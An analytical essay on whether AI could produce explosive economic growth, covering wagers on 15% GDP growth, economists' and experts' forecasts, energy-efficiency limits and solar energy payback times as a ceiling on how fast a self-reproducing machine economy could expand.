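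This list probably makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. The five assumptions are not independent, because AI that quickly automated most jobs would probably automate much of research as well. If each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would therefore probably be higher than the 17% implied by independence. Double-digit growth also doesn't strictly require explosive research. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% even though AI's effect on new ideas adds only about a third of a percentage point to the growth of technology. But such growth would be much harder to sustain without faster research.

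Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline, more than double the current American rate of about 2%. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that the figure isn't a forecast. They suspect that AI insiders expect more mainly because these insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

### The bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet money on this view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll loses if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

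The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these odds, betting on fast growth makes sense for anyone who puts its chance above 20%, even if they think it unlikely. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that by November Moll's stake had doubled to $80,000, against $20,000 on the other side. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and Robin Hanson supported Moll's.

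Hanson could bet against explosive growth by 2033 and still expect it later, since Hanson's own model has the economy doubling every 18 months once machines can do all jobs. The bet also covers only GDP, so Moll would win even if a small automated sector doubled its physical output every year without much effect on GDP. Moll would also win if GDP per person grew by 14% every year.

In another bet, Matthew Barnett wagered against Ted Sanders that, by the start of 2043, either world output or world energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in a single year (described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*).

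### Nordhaus's tests

If explosive growth were approaching, economic statistics might show early signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) worked out what those signs would be. He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which growth accelerates sharply, whether or not any equation reaches infinity.

Nordhaus tested for signs of an approaching singularity, such as rising productivity growth, a capital share of income climbing towards 100% as machines replace workers, and computers and software that make up more of the capital stock and substitute easily for other inputs. He found that productivity growth was slowing instead. According to Futurism, only two of the seven tests showed trends consistent with a singularity. Both implied that it was at least a century away, according to a comment under *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. Nordhaus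 concluded that a singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the version published in 2021.

Those data are now old, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows similar indicators and updates them monthly. On 1 July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
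| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's cost goes to capital along its whole supply chain |
| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford researchers compare recent values with simulations based on data up to 2019, and call the evidence strong when a value is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. They centre the simulations on each indicator's level in 2010, so a trend that began long before modern AI also counts as evidence. Both "strong" indicators are trends of this kind, so they show little about AI in particular.

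The supply-chain measures are the most relevant to whether machines could reproduce themselves. If capital received 100% of the spending on a product, counting its whole supply chain, machines could make that product without human labour. Capital's highest share in any industry has been flat and is below its peak from earlier this century.

The Stanford researchers dropped one of Nordhaus's tests, whether the ratio of capital to output is rising, because they expect this ratio to fall eventually in an automated economy. The growth formula supports this expectation, since annual doubling would require a much lower ratio than today's.

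The neutral readings show that no growth explosion is under way, but they would give little warning of one because early hyperbolic growth is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Computing capacity and GDP

The capacity of AI chips has grown explosively without similar growth in GDP. Raw AI computing capacity grew by more than 200% in both 2024 and 2025, according to a study summarised in FeedBagel's *Measuring the AI Economy*. After allowing for better software, the study estimates that AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. American GDP grew by 2.2% in the year to the end of 2025.

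Growth would have been lower without AI investment. In October 2026, the head of the International Monetary Fund said that AI spending was holding world growth near 3% (Stan, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*, 2026). EconoTimes puts AI investment's contribution to American growth at 1.39 percentage points over the four quarters to September 2026. But this measures what companies spend on chips and data centres, not what anyone produces with them. The benefits of using AI would show up in productivity growth, which has not changed, according to Stanford's figures.

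Current spending on AI may help predict its effect on growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that five large technology companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is equivalent to 2.4% of American GDP, well above the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. They then calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify the investment. They estimate that AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further breakthroughs follow.

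The calculation assumes that companies invest sensibly. Telecommunications companies also expected their spending to pay off, and many went bankrupt. AI investment also can't keep doubling for long in an economy that grows at 2–3%, because it would exceed half of American GDP by 2031. So within a few years, either the economy has to start growing much faster or investment growth has to slow.

### Forecasts on different assumptions

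The forecasts that Cunningham collected range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Most of that range comes from assumptions about how much work AI will do.

The lowest estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. If automation saved 27% of the labour costs of each task, and labour made up a little over half of total costs, total factor productivity would rise by 0.71% over the decade.

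This forecast reflects AI as it was in early 2024. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers tasks that AI could help with then, at the savings early users had achieved. Acemoglu's numbers have held up less well than his argument that displaced workers would move to work that AI does badly, such as health care and skilled trades, which AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains.

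Korinek and colleagues vary the assumptions within a single model to produce three scenarios, but they don't say how likely each one is.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
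| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the substantial scenario exceeds the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario would be enough to win MacAskill's bet, but it requires AI's share of work to rise from about 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% by the start of 2030, doubling roughly every nine or ten months.

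The model leaves out robots and some of the feedback between automation and research, so it can't produce hyperbolic growth. Its fast growth comes from AI spreading through office work, which can happen only once. Growth would presumably slow after 2030, when the projection ends, unless AI also took over physical work or greatly sped up research.

The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 American adults, and the typical answers led to results close to the substantial scenario. 52% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business by itself. About 30% thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

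Specialists expect less growth than the public's answers imply. Between October 2025 and February 2026, according to their summary of the survey, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. They asked for overall forecasts of American economic growth, and for forecasts that assume "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

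| Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They most often cited slow adoption to explain why even this scenario would raise growth so little, giving electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also pointed to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

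Slow adoption alone does not convincingly explain the forecasts in the last column. By the late 2040s, businesses would have had nearly 20 years to adopt machines that outperformed people at most work for the same cost. Factories took longer than that to electrify, but the cost advantage of such machines would probably keep growing. Growth of 3.5% would therefore also require lasting bottlenecks, such as essential tasks that still need people. Some AI experts expected much faster growth. A typical expert put the chance of growth above 9.3% at one in ten.

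Debate has not brought the two sides together. In a 2022 tournament described in Asterisk, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25%. After exchanging arguments, the forecasters lowered their figure to 2.5% and the experts kept theirs. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case, but their views did not converge. Asterisk concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people rely on beliefs they held before they considered AI.

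Forecasts can still change as AI improves. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the paper on explosive growth from automation, once told Understanding AI that AI would need about 40 years to automate all remote jobs (*The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*). By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

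Businesses are adopting AI faster than they adopted electricity or computers. A study cited by Cunningham found that fewer than 5% of American firms used AI in early 2024, while Korinek and colleagues report 18% for late 2025. The surveys may not be fully comparable, but the increase is large for less than two years. AI runs on computers and networks that companies already have, whereas electricity needed new wiring, machines and eventually buildings. Capable AI could also do some of the work of reorganising companies to use it.

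This is a good reason to expect shorter delays in office work. It applies less to factories, mines and building sites, where companies would need millions of robots and new equipment. Offices may still face some delay. In the Kent Clark Center's *AI and growth*, Acemoglu commented that complex organisations take time to adopt new applications.

Another reply is that a delay doesn't prevent explosive growth, which is true if automation creates a feedback loop in which machines build more machines. If the loop starts 20 years late, growth is still just as fast. But if automation brings a one-time gain, slow adoption can spread it over enough years to keep annual growth low. Even a tenfold gain averages only 4.7% a year if businesses take 50 years to adopt the technology. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to forecasts based on AI spreading through existing jobs, but a weaker one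 to forecasts based on self-reproducing machines.

The most important difference is that no earlier invention replaced human labour as a whole. Electric motors and computers took over particular tasks, but the workforce remained the limiting input. If Davidson is right about why growth stopped accelerating, we would expect even major inventions like these to produce 150 years of roughly constant growth.

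The record since 1870 is therefore a good guide to an economy in which machines can do many jobs, but not to one in which they can do them all. In 2026, AI was still doing only a small percentage of the economy's work.

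## Whether energy use must grow as fast as output

An economy that doubles its output every year also doubles its energy use every year, unless energy use per unit of output falls. Worldwide, energy use per unit of output has been falling for decades, but slowly.

### The trend since 1990

Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, part of the official 2026 progress report on the United Nations' energy goals, puts the world's energy intensity in 2023 at 3.76 megajoules per dollar of GDP, or about one kilowatt-hour per dollar. From 2010 to 2023, world GDP rose by 49% (3.1% a year) and energy supply by 19% (1.4% a year), so energy intensity fell by a fifth. In the two decades before, GDP grew by 3.2% a year and energy supply by 1.9%.

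The IEA calculates that energy intensity fell by around 2% a year from 2010 to 2019, but by only 1.3% a year after that. Nearly 200 governments agreed in 2023 to aim for 4% a year by 2030. Among the twenty countries that use the most energy, Britain came closest to that pace, averaging 4% a year from 2010 to 2023. Its energy supply shrank over that period while its economy grew. But a country can lower its energy intensity by importing steel and other goods that take a lot of energy to make, which the world as a whole cannot do.

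Unlike total energy use, electricity demand has begun to grow faster than the world economy, for the first time in three decades excluding crises, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Part of the fall in total energy intensity comes from replacing fuel with electricity, which wastes less energy where people use it. An economy that already ran on electricity could not make that saving again.

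### Energy use after five and ten doublings

The table assumes that output doubles every year and that energy use starts at today's level of about 20 terawatts. It compares constant energy intensity with yearly falls of 2% (close to the best global trend so far) and 20%.

| Yearly fall in energy intensity | Yearly growth in energy use | Energy use after 5 years | Energy use after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
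| None | 100% | 640 terawatts | 20,500 terawatts |
| 2% | 96% | 580 terawatts | 16,700 terawatts |
| 20% | 60% | 210 terawatts | 2,200 terawatts |

A 2% annual fall in energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, would delay the thousandfold increase in energy use by only about four months. A 20% annual fall would delay it by nearly five years, but energy use would still grow 110-fold in the first decade. Energy intensity would have to halve every year to keep energy use constant.

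If energy intensity fell by 20% a year, each year would match the entire improvement from 2010 to 2023. That sounds impossible unless efficiency improves with output rather than with time. Between 2010 and 2023, energy use grew at a rate that would raise it by about 35% for each doubling of GDP, which means energy intensity would fall by about a third per doubling. If that relationship held in an economy that doubled every year, energy intensity would fall by about a third each year, faster than in the last row of the table.

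Energy efficiency may improve quickly at first. When an economy doubles every year, at least half of its equipment is less than a year old, so efficient new designs soon replace old ones. After that, gains would have to come from better designs. Energy use per unit of output would also have to keep falling by a third with each doubling until it reached a fiftieth of today's level, which may be physically impossible.

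### Murphy's limits to efficiency

The physicist Tom Murphy estimated these limits in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?*. About two-thirds of American energy use went through heat engines, such as power stations and car engines, which turn heat into motion or electricity. The largest fraction of the heat that any such engine can convert is

(*T*hot − *T*cold) / *T*hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running at 1,500 kelvin and giving off its waste heat at room temperature could convert at most 80%. Real power stations managed 30–40%, and Murphy thought that engineers could probably not double this.

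Many other devices had little room to improve. Electric motors and power lines were already about 90% efficient, and refrigerators were within a factor of three of their theoretical limit. Large improvements in small uses also save little overall. If ideal heat pumps replaced the furnaces and water heaters that used 10% of the energy budget, total use would fall by only 9%.

Murphy concluded that overall efficiency could roughly double, and that even a threefold or fourfold gain would only delay the limit. Switching to solar and wind power avoids the losses in heat engines, but that gain comes only once. A fourfold improvement offsets two doublings of output, so ten doublings would still raise energy use 256-fold, to about 5,000 terawatts.

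Murphy had calculated that energy use must stop growing, because waste heat would otherwise make the Earth unbearably hot within a few centuries. He then asked what that would mean for GDP. Once efficiency had also reached its limit, activities that need a lot of energy, including farming, manufacturing and transport, could not expand. All further growth would have to come from activities that need little energy, such as finance, fashion and psychotherapy. In Murphy's example, with the economy growing by 5% a year, these low-energy activities make up 98% of it by the end of this century.

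Food and energy would then cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes, although nobody could live without them. Murphy found this absurd because farmers would earn far less than everyone else, and a few rich people could buy the entire energy supply. He therefore expected economic growth to end too, though he acknowledged that this argument was less direct than the one about energy.

### The economists' reply

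The economist Noah Smith answered Murphy on the blog Noahpinion. Smith accepted that energy use cannot grow forever, but pointed out that GDP measures value, and a better film or medicine can be worth more without taking more energy to make. People might also spend more of their lives in virtual worlds, where new goods need little energy. Some would refuse, but the economy could still grow through everyone else.

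Smith also thought it normal for something essential to be cheap. Air is finite and vital, yet it is free, and nobody tries to buy all of it, since the price would rise as they bought. Murphy had accepted that quality of life could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy, although he called this "development" instead of growth. Economists count such improvements as growth if people value them.

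Murphy later replied, in UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, that virtual life needs physical computers and that people will always need food. This shows that an economy needs some energy, but not that its value must stop rising. If energy use stays at a fixed minimum while value grows, energy per unit of value can keep falling without reaching zero.

Smith is right that essential goods can become a tiny part of GDP, as agriculture already has in rich countries. But air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants, so it is a poor comparison for energy at a physical limit. If people still wanted more energy and could not get it, its price would rise as they became richer. If other things were also poor substitutes for energy (an elasticity of substitution below 1), it would take a growing share of spending. Growth might then slow because energy was too expensive, the opposite of the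 situation Murphy thought absurd.

The economists therefore have the better argument about GDP, at least over the next century, which is about as far ahead as Smith thinks economic models are meant to be used. But Murphy has the better argument about physical output. People can value a song twice as much without using more energy, but once steelmaking is close to its efficiency limits, making twice as much steel takes about twice as much energy. In Binder's scenario, machines, metals and power stations double every year, so the economists' reply does little to lower estimates of the energy required.

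### Why self-reproducing machines would need more energy

Energy intensity depends on what an economy makes. In 2023 it was 1.9 megajoules per dollar or less in Britain, Italy and Germany, but above 5 in five of the twenty largest energy users, including Russia and Iran, according to Tracking SDG7. The amount of heavy industry explains part of the difference, as do climate and the age of equipment.

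An economy designed to reproduce its machines would have far more heavy industry than any country today. In Binder's calculation, primary metals grow from 0.6% of output to 7%. Suppose a dollar's worth of metal takes ten times as much energy to make as a dollar's worth of everything else. That change alone would raise the economy's energy intensity by about 55%, before counting the extra construction and machinery. Robots would offset some of this increase because they don't need heated homes or holiday flights. But as long as there were still people, they would keep using much of the energy they now use in homes and cars.

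Industrial energy intensity has also fallen little in recent years. It rose slightly from 2000 to 2010, fell by nearly 2% a year until 2019, and then fell by only 0.2% a year until 2023. In an economy made up mostly of factories, energy intensity would therefore probably fall more slowly than the overall trend of the past few decades suggests.

Falling prices would raise energy use per dollar even further. In the earlier example of goods and nursing with an elasticity of 0.5, factories made 1,024 times as many goods after ten years, but real GDP only doubled. If all the economy's energy went into making those goods, and each still took as much energy as before, total energy use would rise 1,024-fold and energy use per unit of GDP about 500-fold. A forecaster who combined the slow GDP growth with the historical trend in energy intensity would expect total energy use to at most double.

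The same problem limits what official studies of AI and energy can show about full automation. In the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, faster economic growth from AI raises world energy demand in 2035 by only 1–4%. The extra growth comes mainly from knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output takes little energy. This assumption is reasonable for AI that helps with office work, but not for robots that build factories.

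### Why more efficient computing may not save energy

Computing is a major exception to Murphy's factor of two. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

Total energy use has risen anyway. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If each task took a tenth as much energy, they must have done about fifteen times as much work. People use AI more often and give it larger jobs. Generating video or running an AI agent through many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

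Greater efficiency reduces total energy use only if the amount of computing grows more slowly than the energy per computation falls. This seems unlikely while AI is replacing human workers, because each fall in the cost of running an AI worker makes it profitable in more jobs. Companies that own expensive chips also have good reason to keep them running, so they would probably use more efficient software to run more AI workers on the same chips, with about as much electricity as before.

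Cheaper AI workers would also make it worthwhile to build more factories for them to run, and those factories would need energy. So even if computing eventually took hardly any energy, AI could still increase the economy's total energy use.

### How much electricity AI uses now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (billion watts), or about 1.5% of the electricity the world generated. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, while world electricity demand grew by 3%.

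These figures include data centres that mostly store files, stream video and run websites. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) projects that electricity use will triple in AI-focused centres by 2030 and grow by 40% in conventional ones. Together with the IEA's projected total of 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, this implies that AI-focused centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, or roughly 0.5% of world generation. AI's exact share is uncertain because conventional centres also run some AI.

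The projected total for 2030 is about 3% of world electricity demand. The IEA's newer estimate, from November 2026, is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Shortages of memory chips and other constraints make much faster growth before 2030 less likely. The high estimate for 2035 in the IEA's 2025 report was around 4.4% of world demand (PV Tech, *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*).

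Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, extend recent growth much further and calculate that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They treat all data centres as AI, and their growth rates of 15% a year for AI and about 3% for other electricity use actually imply a date closer to 2060. But 15% a year is far slower than annual doubling. If data centres doubled their electricity use every year from 2025, within about six years they would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

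## How fast solar power could expand

An economy that doubled its energy use every year would have to build as much generating capacity each year as it already had. Building that capacity takes energy, so growth depends on how quickly an energy source can generate as much energy as it took to build.

### Energy payback as a speed limit

Suppose a solar panel takes 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make, from mining the materials to installing it, and generates 300 kilowatt-hours a year. Its energy payback time is one year. If a thousand of these panels powered only the production of more panels, they would supply enough energy for 19 new ones in the first week. Because the new panels would also help power production, there would be about 2,700 panels after a year instead of 2,000, and their number would double every 8.3 months.

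With a payback time of *T* years, growth can't exceed a continuous rate of 1/*T*, even if workers, factories and materials are free. Growth would be slower in practice because people and factories need energy for other things too. To grow at a rate *g*, an economy has to put a share *g* × *T* of its energy into new panels. Doubling every year would take 69% of all energy if the payback time were one year, 17% if it were three months and 2% if it were ten days. It would be impossible with a payback time of 1.6 years, because it would take 109%.

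This limit applies only once solar panels supply most of the energy. Until then, other power stations can supply the energy for making panels, so solar power can grow faster than its energy payback time would allow.

### Payback times with present technology

In the fourth part of the series on industrial growth, Binder calculates payback times from the US input-output tables. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce the amount of its own product needed, directly or indirectly, to replace that equipment. The calculation assumes that robots and computers have replaced workers, that factories run at the emergency level described earlier, and that the economy no longer builds things only human workers need.

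| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time in an all-electric solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

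In the solar economy, replacing the electricity used to build equipment takes much longer, partly because solar farms need a lot of equipment for the power they deliver. The factories that make this equipment also use electricity for work done today by burning fuel.

Solar power is therefore by far the slowest industry to reproduce itself. Its payback time alone limits its continuous growth rate to 0.64 a year, just below the 0.69 needed to double annually. Including other industries lowers the limit for the whole economy to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. With fossil fuels, the same economy could double in about seven months. Both doubling times assume that people consume nothing and new equipment starts working immediately.

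In the first part of Binder's series, switching to solar power with batteries lowered the maximum rate from 0.79 to 0.45. That calculation isn't directly comparable with these figures because it still included offices and other capital for human workers, and used solar costs projected for 2030. Comparing its 0.45 with the later 1.15 would exaggerate how much giving up fossil fuels slows growth. Within each set of assumptions, the switch reduces the maximum rate by roughly half.

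Engineers also estimate payback times directly by adding up the energy used to make each component. Binder finds that their published figures are around one year for present-day energy sources, including large farms of silicon panels. However, many studies count a panel's output as the fuel a conventional power station would burn to generate the same electricity. If the station is one-third efficient, this makes the output look three times as large and the payback time a third as long. In an economy that runs on solar power, the relevant output is the electricity itself. Binder's 1.6 years is probably longer than the engineers' figures partly because input-output tables trace purchases through the whole economy, while a study of individual components has to leave some of them out.

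A rough calculation from Binder's figures suggests that halving solar power's payback time would raise the economy's maximum growth rate from 0.48 to about 0.7, roughly enough for annual doubling, before accounting for consumption and delays. Further improvements would help less and less. Even if energy were free, the rate in the fossil-fuel economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

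### Fossil fuels and nuclear power

Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but not for long. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day. If oil use doubled every year, the remaining oil would last just under five years, and burning it would release about as much carbon dioxide as all the oil burned so far.

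Oil use need not grow exactly as fast as the economy, so Binder also estimates that about a third of all the oil ever extracted went into today's buildings and machines. On this basis, doubling the world's capital would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, including the oil that vehicles and other equipment burn in the meantime. A fivefold expansion would take 2,500–3,500 billion barrels, far more than remains.

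Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16% of it, but a tenfold expansion, little more than three doublings, would use most of the rest. Coal resources exceed 10,000 billion tonnes, about 25 times what people have mined so far. The limit on coal would be the climate, because burning a tenth of these resources would release about two and a half times as much carbon dioxide as all the coal burned to date.

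Nuclear power avoids most of these emissions. In Binder's first calculation, it also allowed slightly faster growth than solar power with batteries, but that calculation left out construction delays, which are a bigger problem for reactors. If a reactor takes six years to build, its materials sit unused for about three years on average, long enough for an economy that doubles every year to grow eightfold. A solar farm can start generating as soon as its first rows of panels are in place.

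Binder expects fusion plants, which are still speculative, to take even longer to build, and considers wind and hydropower too limited in scale. That leaves solar power as the best candidate for sustained rapid growth.

### A solar system that lasts one year

Binder then estimates how short the payback time could become after decades of engineering, leaving out speculative technologies such as machines that assemble products atom by atom. The payback time depends on how much material a solar power system contains and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram.

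There is limited room to cut the energy needed to produce each kilogram of material, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Using less material can save far more, since most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive outdoors for 25 years. Panels would not need to last nearly that long in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designs every component to last one year.

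The panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Machines unroll it across the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel.

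Making that square metre takes about 4.1 million joules. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts a quarter of this into electricity, and dust, heat and other losses reduce that by a fifth, to 40 watts. At that rate, the film generates as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

Delivering the electricity takes more energy than making the film. Copper cables carry the current to converters that raise its voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to users. Iron-air batteries store power for the night. They turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but need about a tenth as much material for the same storage.

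| Distance to users | Payback time without storage | Payback time with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

With batteries and 1,000 km of transmission, the film accounts for 1.8 days of the energy payback time, the batteries for 2.0, and cables, converters and power lines for 6.6. On long routes, batteries save more energy than it takes to make them, because without them a line has to carry the whole day's output during the hours of sunshine and needs about two and a half times as much metal.

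### Factories and delays

If factories took no energy to build, a payback time of 10.4 days would let solar capacity double every week. But they do take energy, and the faster an economy grows, the less each factory has produced by the time the economy needs more.

For example, Binder describes a cell for smelting aluminium that takes 2.6 trillion joules to build. Making the aluminium it produces in a year takes about 62 trillion joules, so after 16 days the aluminium has taken as much energy as the cell. The energy used to build the cell is negligible if it runs for years, but in an economy growing so fast that the average cell is only 16 days old, building the cells doubles the energy needed for the aluminium.

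Binder makes similar estimates for 36 processes. For the 1,000 km system with storage, they give the equation

10.4 × *g* + 154 × *g*² = 1

Here *g* is the growth rate per day. The first term is the share of energy that goes into the solar power system, and the second is the share that goes into the factories that make it. The solution is about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

Production and construction delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Even if materials take 12 days to move between factories at every link in the supply chain, it stays at about a month or less. When Binder replaced the lightweight factories in the design with ones as capital-intensive as today's, the doubling time was 32 days, not counting delays.

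The 16-day figure assumes that robots could build most of the factories in two to three weeks, an estimate from the AI model Claude. That is much faster than Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build. But even if every factory took that long, the same equations would still give a doubling time of about 32 days, or about 80 days if every factory took two years.

The result changes so little because the calculation counts only energy. If factories took two years to build and the doubling time were 80 days, about 500 factories would be under construction for every one in operation. A shortage of something other than energy would almost certainly slow growth first.

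### What the design depends on

Nobody has built this system. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached an efficiency of 28% in the laboratory, but companies don't yet make them on a large scale. The cells would also have to survive a year outdoors with very little protection. The proposed battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, although Binder calculates that replacing it with simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

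The film is such a small part of the total that the exact amount of energy needed to make it matters little. If it took ten times as much, the payback time at 1,000 km would still be under four weeks. Durability is more important, because if the film failed within a few weeks, robots would have to replace it constantly, and much of the system's output would go into making new film.

Distance also matters a great deal, as the table shows. The shortest payback times require industry to move to or near sunny places. They also require plenty of cheap robot labour to lay the film and replace it every year.

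Doubling every year with this design, however, would take only about 4% of the electricity generated, even if all the film, cables and batteries wore out after a year and had to be replaced. The energy needed to build solar equipment is therefore a serious obstacle to annual doubling with today's panels, but not a permanent one.

Doubling the whole economy every few weeks is much less certain. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains than plastic film and power lines. Binder thinks these goods could limit growth more than energy does, but finds it hard to work out their minimum production times from physical principles.

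### Solar growth in 2025 and 2026

Solar power is growing much more slowly than any of these limits would allow. The world installed a record 664 gigawatts in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). GreenTech Lead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* puts total capacity at 2.9 terawatts by the end of the year. Capacity therefore grew by about 30% in 2025.

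Other counts of the year's installations range from 605 gigawatts to about 698. The lower figure is the IEA's, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and the higher is from IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The counts differ partly because some measure the direct current that panels can produce, while others measure the alternating current that solar farms can send to the grid. For China, PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* gives 378 gigawatts in direct current and 315 in alternating current.

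Capacity is a panel's output in full sun, so average output is much lower. Solar panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, as pv magazine reports, or an average of 0.32 terawatts. That was 600 terawatt-hours more than in 2024, the largest yearly increase for any energy source except during recoveries from economic shocks.

Growth has since slowed sharply. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to Grengy Solar's *Global Solar Additions Reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA expects 547 gigawatts of new installations in 2026, 14% less than its current figure for 2025 and the first fall in over a decade, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). The research company BloombergNEF cut its 2026 forecast from 649 gigawatts in August to 556 in November, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW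 as China Growth Craters* (2026). BloombergNEF expects installations in China to fall from 383 gigawatts to 243.

Total capacity would still rise by about 19% in 2026 on these forecasts. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026) predicts 6.6 terawatts by 2030, or average growth of about 18% a year from 2025. Annual doubling would bring capacity to more than 90 terawatts by then. The IEA expects 3.6 terawatts of new capacity between 2026 and 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026) in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. That is about 0.6 terawatts a year, slightly less than the world installed in 2025, so the growth it forecasts is closer to linear than exponential.

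The slowdown is mainly because solar electricity has become harder to sell. Øvrebø reports that Chinese producers now have to sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. In several large markets, solar farms also have to switch off more often to avoid overloading the grid. The energy needed to make panels can't explain the slowdown. With an energy payback time of one year and growth of 30%, making new panels takes about a quarter of the electricity that existing panels generate, and other power stations generate far more than solar panels do.

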